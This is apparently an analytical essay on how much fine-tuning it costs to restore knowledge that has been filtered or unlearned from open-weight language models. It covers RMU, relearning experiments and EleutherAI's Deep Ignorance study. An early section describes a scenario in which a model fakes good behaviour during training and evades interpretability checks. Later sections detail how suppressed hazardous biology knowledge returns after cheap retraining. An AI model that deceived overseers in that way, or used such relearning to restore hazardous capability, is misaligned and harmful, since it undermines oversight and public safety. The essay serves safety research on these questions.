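# The cost of restoring filtered AI research ability to open-weight models by fine-tuning

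## What would be withheld, and what it means to restore it

A large language model gets most of its abilities from the text it trains on, so a developer can make it weak in a subject by removing material on that subject from the data before training. This is usually called data filtering. Most of the interest so far has been in filtering out knowledge that might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, but developers could filter out machine learning in the same way. A model trained without machine learning papers, training code or practice on research tasks should have little AI research ability, meaning knowledge of machine learning and the skill to plan, run and interpret experiments that improve AI systems.

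If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, outsiders can only send it requests. But anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (also called weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output), run the model and train it further. They can also gather the missing papers and code, much of which is public, and train the model on them. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumed that this requires "significant know-how, money and time". Whether that is true matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights at all, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

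### The proposal

The simplest version of the idea appears in a LessWrong forum post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, which is concerned more with deception by the model than with misuse by people. A model with goals its developers did not intend might behave well during training only to avoid correction. To do this, it would need to know that it is a model in training, roughly how the training procedure would change it, how training differs from later use, and what its overseers reward and look out for. To get past researchers who inspect its internal activity, it would also need some idea of how such inspection works. Papers and forum posts contain most of this information, and according to the post, a model could almost certainly not work it out from scratch. The post therefore suggests removing these documents from the training data. The crude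 version leaves out LessWrong, its sister site the Alignment Forum, and the machine learning papers on the preprint server arXiv, which would remove about 80% of the relevant material by the post's rough guess.

The author also considers how filtering would affect the model's general ability. Training on code seems to improve reasoning in general, and training on machine learning papers might too, because they are high-quality text. The author doubts that removing the forum posts would hurt, because they are such a small amount of text, but is less sure about the papers and would accept some loss of ability if necessary.

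The volume of text is no obstacle to filtering. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a collection of 25.25 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The open Marin project removed 13.66 billion of them, about 0.05%, as a routine step because the documents contained benchmark answers. But Held also observes that some documents are worth repeating many times in training because they demonstrate key skills, so a small share of the tokens could still matter a lot.

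Another objection in the LessWrong post bears more directly on open weights. Many researchers hope to use AI models as assistants in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and a model that has never seen such research would be a poor assistant. The post proposes filtering first, checking that the model is safe, and only then training it on the withheld research under close watch. This assumes that later training can restore the ability at a tolerable cost. That is convenient inside a laboratory, but once the weights are public, anyone who has downloaded them can take the same step.

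Later proposals are narrower. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes filtering out details of particular training environments, evaluations and oversight mechanisms, but admits that the case so far rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic similarly suggested, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removing AI research papers that describe effective strategies for sabotage, deception and the like. A model filtered in either way could still be competent at machine learning engineering.

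Withholding AI research ability as a whole is a bigger undertaking. It is worth considering now because models have begun to speed up the development of their successors. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

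### How a model learns, and how it can fail to

Developers have converged on three stages of training, which *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) briefly describes. In the first, pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of general text and repeatedly predicts the next token. Its average error is called the loss, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. The second stage is shorter and uses better, more specialised text. The third turns the text predictor into an assistant that reasons and uses tools.

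Much of that last stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. This works without worked answers for the model to copy, but the task's result must be scorable and the model must succeed now and then, or there is nothing to reinforce.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. When the data is a large amount of plain text, it is also called continued pretraining. As in the first stage of training, the model makes predictions and its weights are adjusted based on the measured error. Outsiders can do this to an open-weight model without permission or monitoring.

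In Chen and colleagues' filtering pipeline, a classifier scores every document for harmfulness, the developer discards those above a threshold, and the model trains from scratch on the rest. A stricter threshold removes more of the withheld domain, which is the subject the developer wants gone, but also more of the retained domain, which is everything the model should stay good at. The damage falls mostly on neighbouring subjects. A filter aimed at weapons hurt ordinary chemistry and biology, and one aimed at machine learning would probably hurt programming, statistics and mathematics first.

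Unlearning, unlike filtering, starts with a model that has already learned the material and alters it so that it no longer shows the knowledge. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term, would reserve it for methods that produce a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified part of the training data. A filtered model is more or less that retrained model, so filtering sets the standard that unlearning tries to reach with less compute. Unlearning usually falls short of this standard. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge and leave it in the model. Hidden knowledge takes less fine-tuning to restore than absent knowledge, because the model doesn't have to learn it again.

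### Facts, code and practice tasks

"Machine learning material" covers at least three kinds of thing, and a developer could withhold any of them without the others.

Facts come from papers, textbooks, lecture notes and forum threads. They include what a learning rate is, which architectures work at which size, and what happened when somebody tried a given trick. Code comes from public repositories, and includes training loops, data loaders, configuration files and the scripts that evaluate a finished model. Someone has to build the practice tasks with automatic scoring, because they are not text that can be collected from the web. A typical task might give the model a slow training script and a time limit, and award points for every minute saved at equal accuracy. A developer withholds these tasks by leaving them out of the reinforcement learning stage.

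Suppose the loss in a training run falls steadily for 20,000 steps, then jumps and never comes back down. A model that has read the textbooks knows the likely causes: a learning rate that is too high, a corrupt batch of data, an overflow in low-precision arithmetic, or a restart that lost part of the optimiser's state. A competent engineer opens the logs and sees that the gradients started growing 300 steps before the jump. She checks which data file the run was reading at that moment, restarts from the last saved copy with that file skipped, and watches whether the jump recurs. She picks this test because it takes an hour and the alternatives take days. If the loss jumps again, she has to give up the theory that the file was to blame and start over.

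Fine-tuning a filtered model on the withheld textbooks restores its ability to recite their contents. It may or may not restore the practical ability to do research, which depends on choosing actions in sequence and responding to the results. A filtered model might also have the practical ability without the textbook knowledge, which is at least as awkward for the developer. For example, a model that has never read about loss spikes, but is good at debugging software in general, could well find the corrupt file that caused one just by looking through the data.

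Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* divides the skills of AI research into software engineering, which produces the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth trying. Hardly any developer would want to release a model that cannot program, so most of the software engineering ability would stay in the model. Filtering could then remove only the part specific to machine learning, and anyone restoring AI research ability would start with a large share of it already there. Papers mostly report the experiments that worked and contain little about how researchers chose which ones to run, so it is not obvious that removing papers from the training data would remove research taste, or that fine-tuning on them would restore it.

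### When has the ability come back?

Recovery here means the point at which a filtered model matches an otherwise identical unfiltered model on a stated measure. The recovery cost is the tokens, compute, money and labour needed to reach that point. *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to suppress a subject during pretraining, measures this cost as the amount of fine-tuning on the withheld domain needed to match the unfiltered model. It first tunes the learning rate, following *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), an earlier study of medical knowledge. A badly chosen learning rate makes fine-tuning less efficient, so any safeguard looks harder to undo than it is.

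The words "on a stated measure" do a lot of work in that definition. There are three obvious candidates.

One is equal loss on text from the withheld domain. Loss is cheap to compute and registers very small changes. It also registers things nobody cares about, such as citation style and notation. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, dealt with this by keeping ordinary scientific papers in the general training data, in the same format as the withheld ones, so that a gap in loss would reflect the subject and not the formatting. They also convert loss into compute. Let L(s) be the loss of an unfiltered baseline on some subject after s steps of training, and L⁻¹ the inverse, which gives the step at which the baseline reached a given loss. The compute ratio of another model M is then

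L⁻¹(loss of M) ÷ L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline).

A ratio of 0.1 means that M predicts text on the subject only as well as the baseline did a tenth of the way through its training. Converting loss to compute is useful because loss falls more and more slowly during training, so the last small improvement can take as much compute as all the earlier ones together. The ratio doesn't measure the compute needed to restore the ability, because the baseline was learning everything at once, while a fine-tuner can concentrate on the one missing subject in a model that already handles language and reasoning.

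Restoration could also mean matching the unfiltered model's score on exam questions, usually multiple choice. Scores are easy to understand, but the gap to close can be very small. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, filtering lowered accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where blind guessing gives 25%. This is a 33% reduction relative to chance, as they report, but less than three percentage points. An exam also covers only a small part of a subject, so fine-tuning on the documents from which the questions came may raise the score to the unfiltered level while the model still lacks much of the other knowledge.

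The measure that ultimately matters is whether both models do equally well on real tasks when given the same research problem and computing budget. It is also the most expensive and noisiest measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even in ordinary models, from which nothing has been removed.

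These measures can give quite different costs for the same model. A modest number of well-chosen papers might be enough for the exam. Matching the loss across the whole field would probably take far more text, since it requires the obscure parts as well as the famous ones. Restoring performance on real tasks might cost more than either, because reading does not replace practice and someone has to build and run the practice tasks. Or it might cost very little, if general programming skill and a folder of papers to consult make up for most of what is missing.

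### Counting the compute

A standard rule of thumb for compute is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which accounts for 2 of the 6. Working backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as many operations, which accounts for the other 4. Each operation is one FLOP, and an exaFLOP is 10^18 FLOPs.

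The first large filtering experiment, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of the withheld biology. The rule gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 12 exaFLOP. A single data-centre GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in under nine hours. Pretraining the same model on 550 billion tokens takes about 22,800 exaFLOP, more than 1,800 times as much. This gap is why people suspect that withholding cannot work once the weights are released, though it does not show whether 300 million tokens are enough to restore what was withheld.

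The rule doesn't count the compute needed to generate the model's attempts in reinforcement learning, which is about 2 operations per parameter per token, including for attempts that fail. If the task is itself a machine learning experiment, running it also requires GPUs. The rule also omits the labor of collecting data and any failed training runs. Some fine-tuners save memory and compute with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, but Roland and colleagues caution that it may lack the capacity to learn abilities at the scale of pretraining.

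### Evidence from neighbouring subjects

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that removes AI research ability from a model and measures the cost of restoring it. In the closest work, O'Brien and colleagues at Geodesic Research and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, deliberately targeted a narrower set of knowledge. They pretrained models with and without information relevant to subverting human control. The filtered models had much less of that knowledge but kept their general knowledge of machine learning, which is the part at issue here. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much text about aligned and misaligned AI went into the pretraining of 6.9-billion-parameter models, but it measured the models' behaviour, not their research ability.

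The measurements of recovery therefore come from other subjects. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data, and Roland and colleagues worked with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, left viral proteins out of the training data for models trained on protein sequences instead of prose. Most of these tests concern facts or patterns in specialised text. The Lisp test comes closest to testing a skill, but it measured loss on Lisp code and didn't require the model to write a working program.

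## Relearning from small samples after knowledge has been suppressed

Researchers have run far more retraining experiments on unlearned models than on filtered ones, because unlearning takes minutes and pretraining a filtered model takes months of GPU time. Typically, they use an unlearning method to lower a model's score on facts it knows, then fine-tune the model on a small sample and measure how much of the lost score returns. Most of it usually returns. Whether a filtered model would recover as much depends on why unlearned models recover.

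### How RMU works

The usual baseline is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The benchmark is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and many later experiments use it too.

As a model reads, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, which is the model's internal representation of the text at that point. RMU trains a few of the lower layers to replace this representation with fixed noise when the text concerns the withheld domain, and to leave it alone otherwise. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) writes the training loss as a sum of two averages over tokens:

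‖M(t) − c·u‖² on withheld text + α × ‖M(t) − M_ref(t)‖² on retained text.

Here M(t) is the representation of token t in the model being trained, M_ref(t) is its representation in the original model, u is the noise vector, c sets its size, and α sets how strongly training protects the retained domain. The later layers then receive noise instead of information about biology, and the model's answers become guesses.

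A model can satisfy RMU's loss without removing the facts from its weights, because the lower layers only have to recognise the subject and scramble its representation. Models trained with RMU do react strongly to keywords, distorting the representation of every token that follows a hazardous concept in the prompt.

### Retraining on some facts, testing on others

If a model gets a fact right after being retrained on it, even though unlearning was meant to remove it, the fact may have remained in the model's weights, or the model may have learned it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates these explanations.

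The test is based on a strict definition of removal. For example, unlearning has removed the answer to whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 if the weights would look no different in a world where the true answer was 1949. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this mutual information directly for a large model, so the test estimates it.

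The test requires facts where knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. The researchers make the model unlearn all the facts, split them at random into a set T and a set V, retrain the model on T, and test it on V. Deeb and Roger used five groups of 157 facts, retraining on four groups (628 facts) and testing on the fifth. They made up to six passes over the 628 facts, tried several learning rates, kept the best result, and averaged over two different splits. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

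Three of their datasets covered things the model had learned in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the general exam MMLU, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones taken out. For MMLU they split by subject, so the model retrained on four groups of subjects and sat the test in a fifth. On Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, they tried RMU, a method that trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, and a method that trains it on wrong answers. Their main results count only runs that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on retained material. The outcome measure was

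recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

The recovery rate after retraining was at least 88% for every unlearning method on all three datasets. Even when RMU was applied harshly enough to reduce accuracy on the retained material to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the dates.

The right answers to V can only have come from T or from the weights. To rule out T, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. It reached at most 31.2% on the people left out of the retraining, where guessing gives 25%. So training on some facts of this kind teaches almost nothing about the others, and a model that gets the others right must have had them already. The likely explanation is that unlearning had taught the model a general habit of garbling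 the subject, and retraining on T broke the habit for everything at once. (The control covers only the birthdays. For the historical dates and the WMDP questions, independence rests on how carefully the researchers chose them.)

They also built a case where the knowledge was certainly still present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the targeted birthdays but stayed at 82% on the rest. Retraining quickly brought the targeted ones back to 83%.

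The result was different for birthdays that the model had learned in ordinary fine-tuning. RMU again hid them without removing them, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes, which are easier to actually remove. If so, the many benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them overstate how durable unlearning is. A low recovery rate also doesn't prove removal, because a method could in principle hide each fact in a different part of the network, and undoing the suppression of one fact would then not uncover the rest.

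### How little retraining is enough

More recently, in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) gave every unlearned model the same retraining, five passes over 50 documents from the withheld domain. That is at most a few hundred thousand tokens. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes around 0.01 exaFLOP, or less than a minute on one data-centre GPU. The *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning run used about a thousand times as much compute.

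On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU had cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 69.8% to 32.9%. Fine-tuning on the 50 documents raised it to 69.4%. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions had fallen from 44.2% to 25.9%, and it rose back to 44.1%. RMU had also lowered scores in neighbouring subjects such as college biology and virology, and these returned to their original level as well. Three other methods had substantially lowered the model's biology score while leaving it usable. After fine-tuning, those scores were between 68.7% and 69.7%.

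Some models regained almost nothing. Three methods had damaged the 8-billion-parameter model so badly that its general accuracy was near chance, and training on 50 biology documents could not repair it. On the larger Qwen3-32B, most methods had never suppressed the knowledge, so there was nothing to recover. Recovery scores alone would make both groups look tamper-resistant.

Recovery is sometimes only partial. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that retrained models stayed below the original, and that the gap widened when 30% to 50% of the material had been unlearned. The wider gap could mean that heavier unlearning destroys some knowledge, or only that it does damage that a short retraining run doesn't fix.

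Two papers suggest why suppressed knowledge may be easy to relearn. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), existing unlearning methods mostly change the dominant directions in a model's representations, and retraining easily reverses those changes. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a small model to recite one sentence, applied five published unlearning methods, and fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity. The classifier still identified the sentence perfectly after all five.

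### What the retraining data must contain

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether the fine-tuner needs the removed material itself. It compares several kinds of retraining data on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of invented authors. The model learns all the authors, then unlearns a tenth of them. The score, extraction strength, is 1 minus the share of an answer that the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word, so a model that needs none of the answer scores 1.

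After unlearning with RMU, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.035. One pass of training on both the forgotten and the retained biographies raised the score to 0.461. Training on paraphrases of the forgotten biographies gave only 0.037, and training on the retained biographies alone gave 0.039. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues conclude that retraining is effective when it uses the original examples, and that substitutes recover far less.

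The paper's results support a narrower claim. Training on the original biographies alone scored 0.038, no better than training on the paraphrases, and an even mixture of forgotten and retained biographies scored only 0.087. The full set is ten times as large as the forgotten part, so one pass over it takes about ten times as many updates. The successful run therefore had both the originals and much more training, and the comparison can't fully separate their effects.

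In other runs, relearning didn't require any of the original material. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, which lowered its WMDP cybersecurity score from 44.6% to 27.0%. Retraining only on *retained* material raised it to 42.4%. Their explanation is that fine-tuning can change a weight only if the training data activates it. RMU's changes are largely in weights that ordinary text also activates, so training on ordinary text can undo them.

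### Stored and absent knowledge

The most useful comparison in *Distance Is Not Enough* is between the unlearned model and one that had never seen the forgotten authors. The second model had learned only the other 90% of the authors, so it is the TOFU equivalent of a perfectly filtered model. Both models were then trained on the full set of biographies with the same settings.

| Passes over the full set | Unlearned with RMU | Never shown the facts |
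|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.461 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.649 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.365 |

Before retraining, the unlearned model does slightly worse on the removed facts than a model never trained on them. After one pass through the retraining data it does much better, and after ten it reproduces nearly all of them, while the other model must still be given about 63% of an answer to complete the rest. The choice of learning rate doesn't explain the gap. Across the five rates that Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tried, one pass brought the never-trained model to at most 0.135 and the RMU model to 0.611. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports the same contrast with a smaller sample. After retraining on a random tenth of the removed data, the RMU model's extraction strength rebounds, while that of a model trained only on the retained data stays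 low throughout.

Suppressed knowledge is still stored in the weights, and fine-tuning on a small sample is usually enough to restore most of it, including parts the sample doesn't mention. Knowledge that is absent from the weights has to come from the new training data. If 10,000 unguessable facts are missing, the fine-tuner must find text containing all of them and train the model on it until it learns them, and learning the first 600 doesn't help it learn the rest.

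Most of what a model needs to learn about a subject is less arbitrary than an invented person's birthday, and related knowledge helps the model learn it faster. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* by training BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to tell world news from business news. A model with random weights had not reached the target after 1,000 updates. A pretrained model that had never practised the task reached it in about 75. A model that had learned the task and then unlearned it took about 252, so in this test relearning the suppressed ability took longer than learning it for the first time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the unlearned model also had to keep up its accuracy on other news categories, while the never-taught one did not. Still, most of the speedup over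 random weights clearly came from general language ability.

### Why missing information does not guarantee slow recovery

Actually removing information from a model does not necessarily make the model resistant to tampering. Rosati and colleagues prove this with an example small enough to check by hand.

A model that never learned a task can still learn it in one fine-tuning step if it already has an input feature that fits the task exactly and lacks only the connection from that feature to the output. Suppose the input x is either −1 or +1, the right answer is x, and the model outputs a·x, where a is its only relevant weight. If the developer filters out every example of this task, a stays at 0 and the model outputs 0 for every input. Its weights then contain no information about the excluded data, and its output contains none about the right answer. During fine-tuning, the loss on any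 example is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1, so one step of size 1 takes a to 1 and the model answers every input correctly.

Their other argument is that rescaling a model's weights can change how fast it trains without adding or removing information. If a model computes w₁ × w₂ × x, then doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves its outputs unchanged but doubles the slope of the loss with respect to w₂, so the same training procedure changes the model differently. Large models allow similar rescalings, which take very little compute. A guarantee based on information alone would have to hold for the fastest-training version of the model that anyone can produce by rescaling.

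Rosati and colleagues then tested rescaling on the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models, training each on 1,172 WMDP biology questions and testing on 100 others. The unfiltered model took 125 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions. The filtered model took 150, or 125 after rescaling. On the test questions, the unfiltered model finished at 60.0%, the filtered one at 45.3%, and the rescaled filtered one at 54.0%. When the unfiltered model was rescaled in the direction that slows learning, it took 225 updates and scored 42.7% on the test, both worse than the filtered model's results. The researchers interpret this as evidence that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own.

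That seems too strong. They sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but never tried to speed up the unfiltered one, so the experiment doesn't compare the two at their best. The rescaled filtered model also remained six points behind on the test questions, though with three runs and 100 questions that gap could be noise. They also used plain gradient descent, and the rescaling result may not carry over to other training procedures.

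The proof is sound, but it concerns the number of updates, not how much material the fine-tuner has to collect. In the one-step example, the training data had to supply the right answer because the model contained no information about whether to output x or −x. Filtering can therefore force people to find the missing facts, even if it can't force them to train for long once they have them. This is weak protection for machine learning because so many of the papers are public.

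### If some papers slip through the filter

No filter catches everything, so a model filtered for AI research would be a mixture of the two cases. The mixture depends on how often each fact appears in the original data. Suppose the filter catches 95% of relevant documents and its misses are random. An idea that appears in 2,000 documents, such as what a learning rate does, still appears in about 100 after filtering, and the model probably learns it. A detail that appears in three documents has only a 14% chance of surviving in at least one. Real misses would be less random because a classifier tends to overlook the same kinds of document, such as physics papers that involve training a neural network, so whole topics could get through.

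Knowledge that slipped through the filter would behave differently from knowledge suppressed by RMU. A filtered model hasn't been trained to scramble the subject, so the leaked knowledge shows up in its answers from the start, and retraining on a few papers wouldn't uncover more. The obscure details would still have to be taught. However, if the developer notices the leaks and runs an unlearning method on them, the leaked knowledge becomes suppressed and could return after retraining on a few dozen documents.

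A single paper that the filter misses may also have too little effect on the model to matter. Rosati and colleagues work through a model with one weight that is trained on one forbidden example and then on many harmless ones, each of which shrinks the effect of the forbidden one by a fixed fraction. With a step size of 0.1 and 50 harmless examples afterwards, the remaining effect is about 0.0005 on a scale where full knowledge is 1. Someone who inspected the weight could still read the forbidden answer from its sign, but fine-tuning starts from almost the same loss and takes almost as long as if the example had never appeared. In their experiments with a 160-million-parameter language model, recovery tended to be faster the later the target material had appeared in training. This suggests that a filter matters most in the last stages of pretraining, where developers use their most specialised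 text.

All of this applies best to facts. Deeb and Roger point out that their test doesn't work for an ability like coding, because practice on some coding tasks improves performance on others, so the tasks can't be split into two independent sets. The same is true of planning and debugging experiments. To restore research skill, a fine-tuner needs only enough practice tasks for the skill to carry over to situations those tasks don't cover, and the number of missing facts doesn't indicate how many that is.

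## The largest retraining test of a filtered language model

Teaching a model facts it never learned should take more text than uncovering suppressed ones. *Deep Ignorance* is the largest attempt to measure this in a language model. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains open models, published it in August 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained models from scratch with and without certain biology text, then trained the filtered ones on about 300 million more tokens to try to teach them what they had missed.

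### The filter

The filtering targeted the knowledge tested by the WMDP biology questions, which is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. A typical question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The models differed only in their filtering. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens, half of them from academic papers, Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites and instruction data.

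The filter has two stages. For the first, the researchers had a language model pick out specialist terms from 15,231 relevant papers, then dropped the terms that were also common in general biology. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of the remaining 6,178 terms. In the second stage, a small classifier read the flagged documents, and the filter removed a document only if the classifier gave it a high enough probability of being relevant. The researchers set this threshold at 0.0105, or about 1%. Running both stages on all the data added less than 1% to the training compute.

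The main experiments compare a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter used only the keyword list and removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents in the final stage. The weak filter did the same to the web documents but added the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once to match the unfiltered model's token count.

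Both versions discarded a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. Even with the classifier, the filter discarded documents such as a news story about oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a forum question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering. A keyword filter for machine learning would probably do worse, because it would have to rely on words like "gradient", "training" and "loss".

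### What the filtered models knew

A model can score 46% on WMDP by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. EleutherAI therefore removed 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, leaving 868 multiple-choice questions.

It also used 1,076 cloze questions, a second format in which the model is never shown the options side by side. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each candidate answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. This makes it harder for the model to answer by elimination.

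| Filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU (general exam) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored close to chance on cloze questions. They still did noticeably better than chance on multiple choice, through leaked knowledge, general biology knowledge or skill at eliminating wrong answers. The strong filter lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it.

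Small differences in the table don't mean much. The weak filter removed less text than the strong one but produced a lower multiple-choice score. The weakly filtered model's higher general average comes mostly from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It's hard to see why removing virology text would help with that, and the gain may only reflect variation between training runs.

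The researchers also checked whether the filtered models just lacked practice with multiple-choice exams. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 exam documents, after removing those that the keyword list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the biology questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

### The retraining runs

EleutherAI retrained the models on the 24,453 papers that accompany WMDP, from which the benchmark's creators drew its questions. Two passes over these papers took roughly 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens. The researchers ran this four times per model, twice updating all the parameters and twice with LoRA, and plotted the average. Earlier attempts to restore dual-use biology knowledge in models of at least a billion parameters had used at most 3,000 steps.

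The researchers also retrained unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking in the same way. Circuit breaking is an unlearning method that, like RMU, trains a model to scramble its internal representation of the unwanted subject. These models returned to the unfiltered score after a small amount of retraining. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text also restored their scores, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores. These results fit the explanation that circuit breaking hides knowledge a model has already learned, while filtering keeps the model from learning it.

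EleutherAI reports that every model's score rose after training on the papers, but that the filtered models still ended up "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, described them as "still well below the no-filtering baseline".

The weakly filtered model began 9.0 points behind the unfiltered model on multiple choice and 9.6 behind on cloze questions, and the strongly filtered one began 7.6 and 11.9 points behind. Both had made up some of the difference when the runs ended, but neither had caught up. EleutherAI published the results as curves, without a table of final scores, so there is no exact figure for how much each model recovered.

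### Did 300 million tokens undo the filtering?

Later descriptions of this result contradict each other. Maiwald and colleagues cite it as evidence that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. According to a University of Oxford press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025), the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

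The scores rose with further training, so the press release is wrong on that point. EleutherAI makes a weaker claim. It calls a filtered model tamper-resistant if the model's score stays below the unfiltered model's after retraining, and it doesn't expect filtering to withstand an arbitrary amount of good data.

Maiwald and colleagues appear to have treated 305 million tokens as an upper bound on the training the filtered models need to catch up. It is a lower bound, because the models were still behind when the researchers stopped there. The wording of the researchers' paper may have caused the misreading, since saying that a model resists "up to 10,000 steps" can suggest that it stops resisting at step 10,000.

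The curves for cloze questions support EleutherAI's reading fairly clearly. The filtered models started near chance, and tricks for choosing between options help little in this format. The filtered models also finished behind on multiple choice, but this evidence is weaker because the initial gap was smaller and part of the score reflects exam technique.

The researchers also retrained the unfiltered model on the same papers, and its score rose in both formats. A filtered model could therefore in principle pass the unfiltered model's original score, 36.3% on cloze questions, and still trail the retrained unfiltered model. EleutherAI's written summaries don't distinguish between comparisons with the original score and comparisons with the retrained one. The original score matters more to a developer deciding whether to filter, because it represents the ability that the developer chose to withhold.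 Retraining on 305 million tokens did not bring the filtered models level with an unfiltered model given the same extra training, but it is less certain whether it restored the ability that the filter had removed.

A determined fine-tuner might also do better than these runs. Someone who wanted the ability back would keep the model from the best of the four runs, so the best result matters more than the average. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifteenth of the peak rate in pretraining, and a higher one might have worked faster. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, picked the rate that worked fastest for each model. EleutherAI tried to make the retraining as strong as it could, but acknowledges that other methods could probably extract more.

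The test favored the fine-tuner in one respect, because the exam questions were drawn from the same papers used for retraining. For the 2026 conference version of the work, EleutherAI also retrained the models on the 80,000 removed documents that the classifier had scored highest. After 150 million tokens, the models had gained noticeably less than from 150 million tokens of the WMDP papers, especially on cloze questions. The researchers expect the difference to shrink for someone who has everything the filter removed. If the removed web documents were of average length, the strong filter took out around 42 billion tokens, more than 250 times the size of the WMDP collection, though much of that text was about unrelated subjects such as oil prices.

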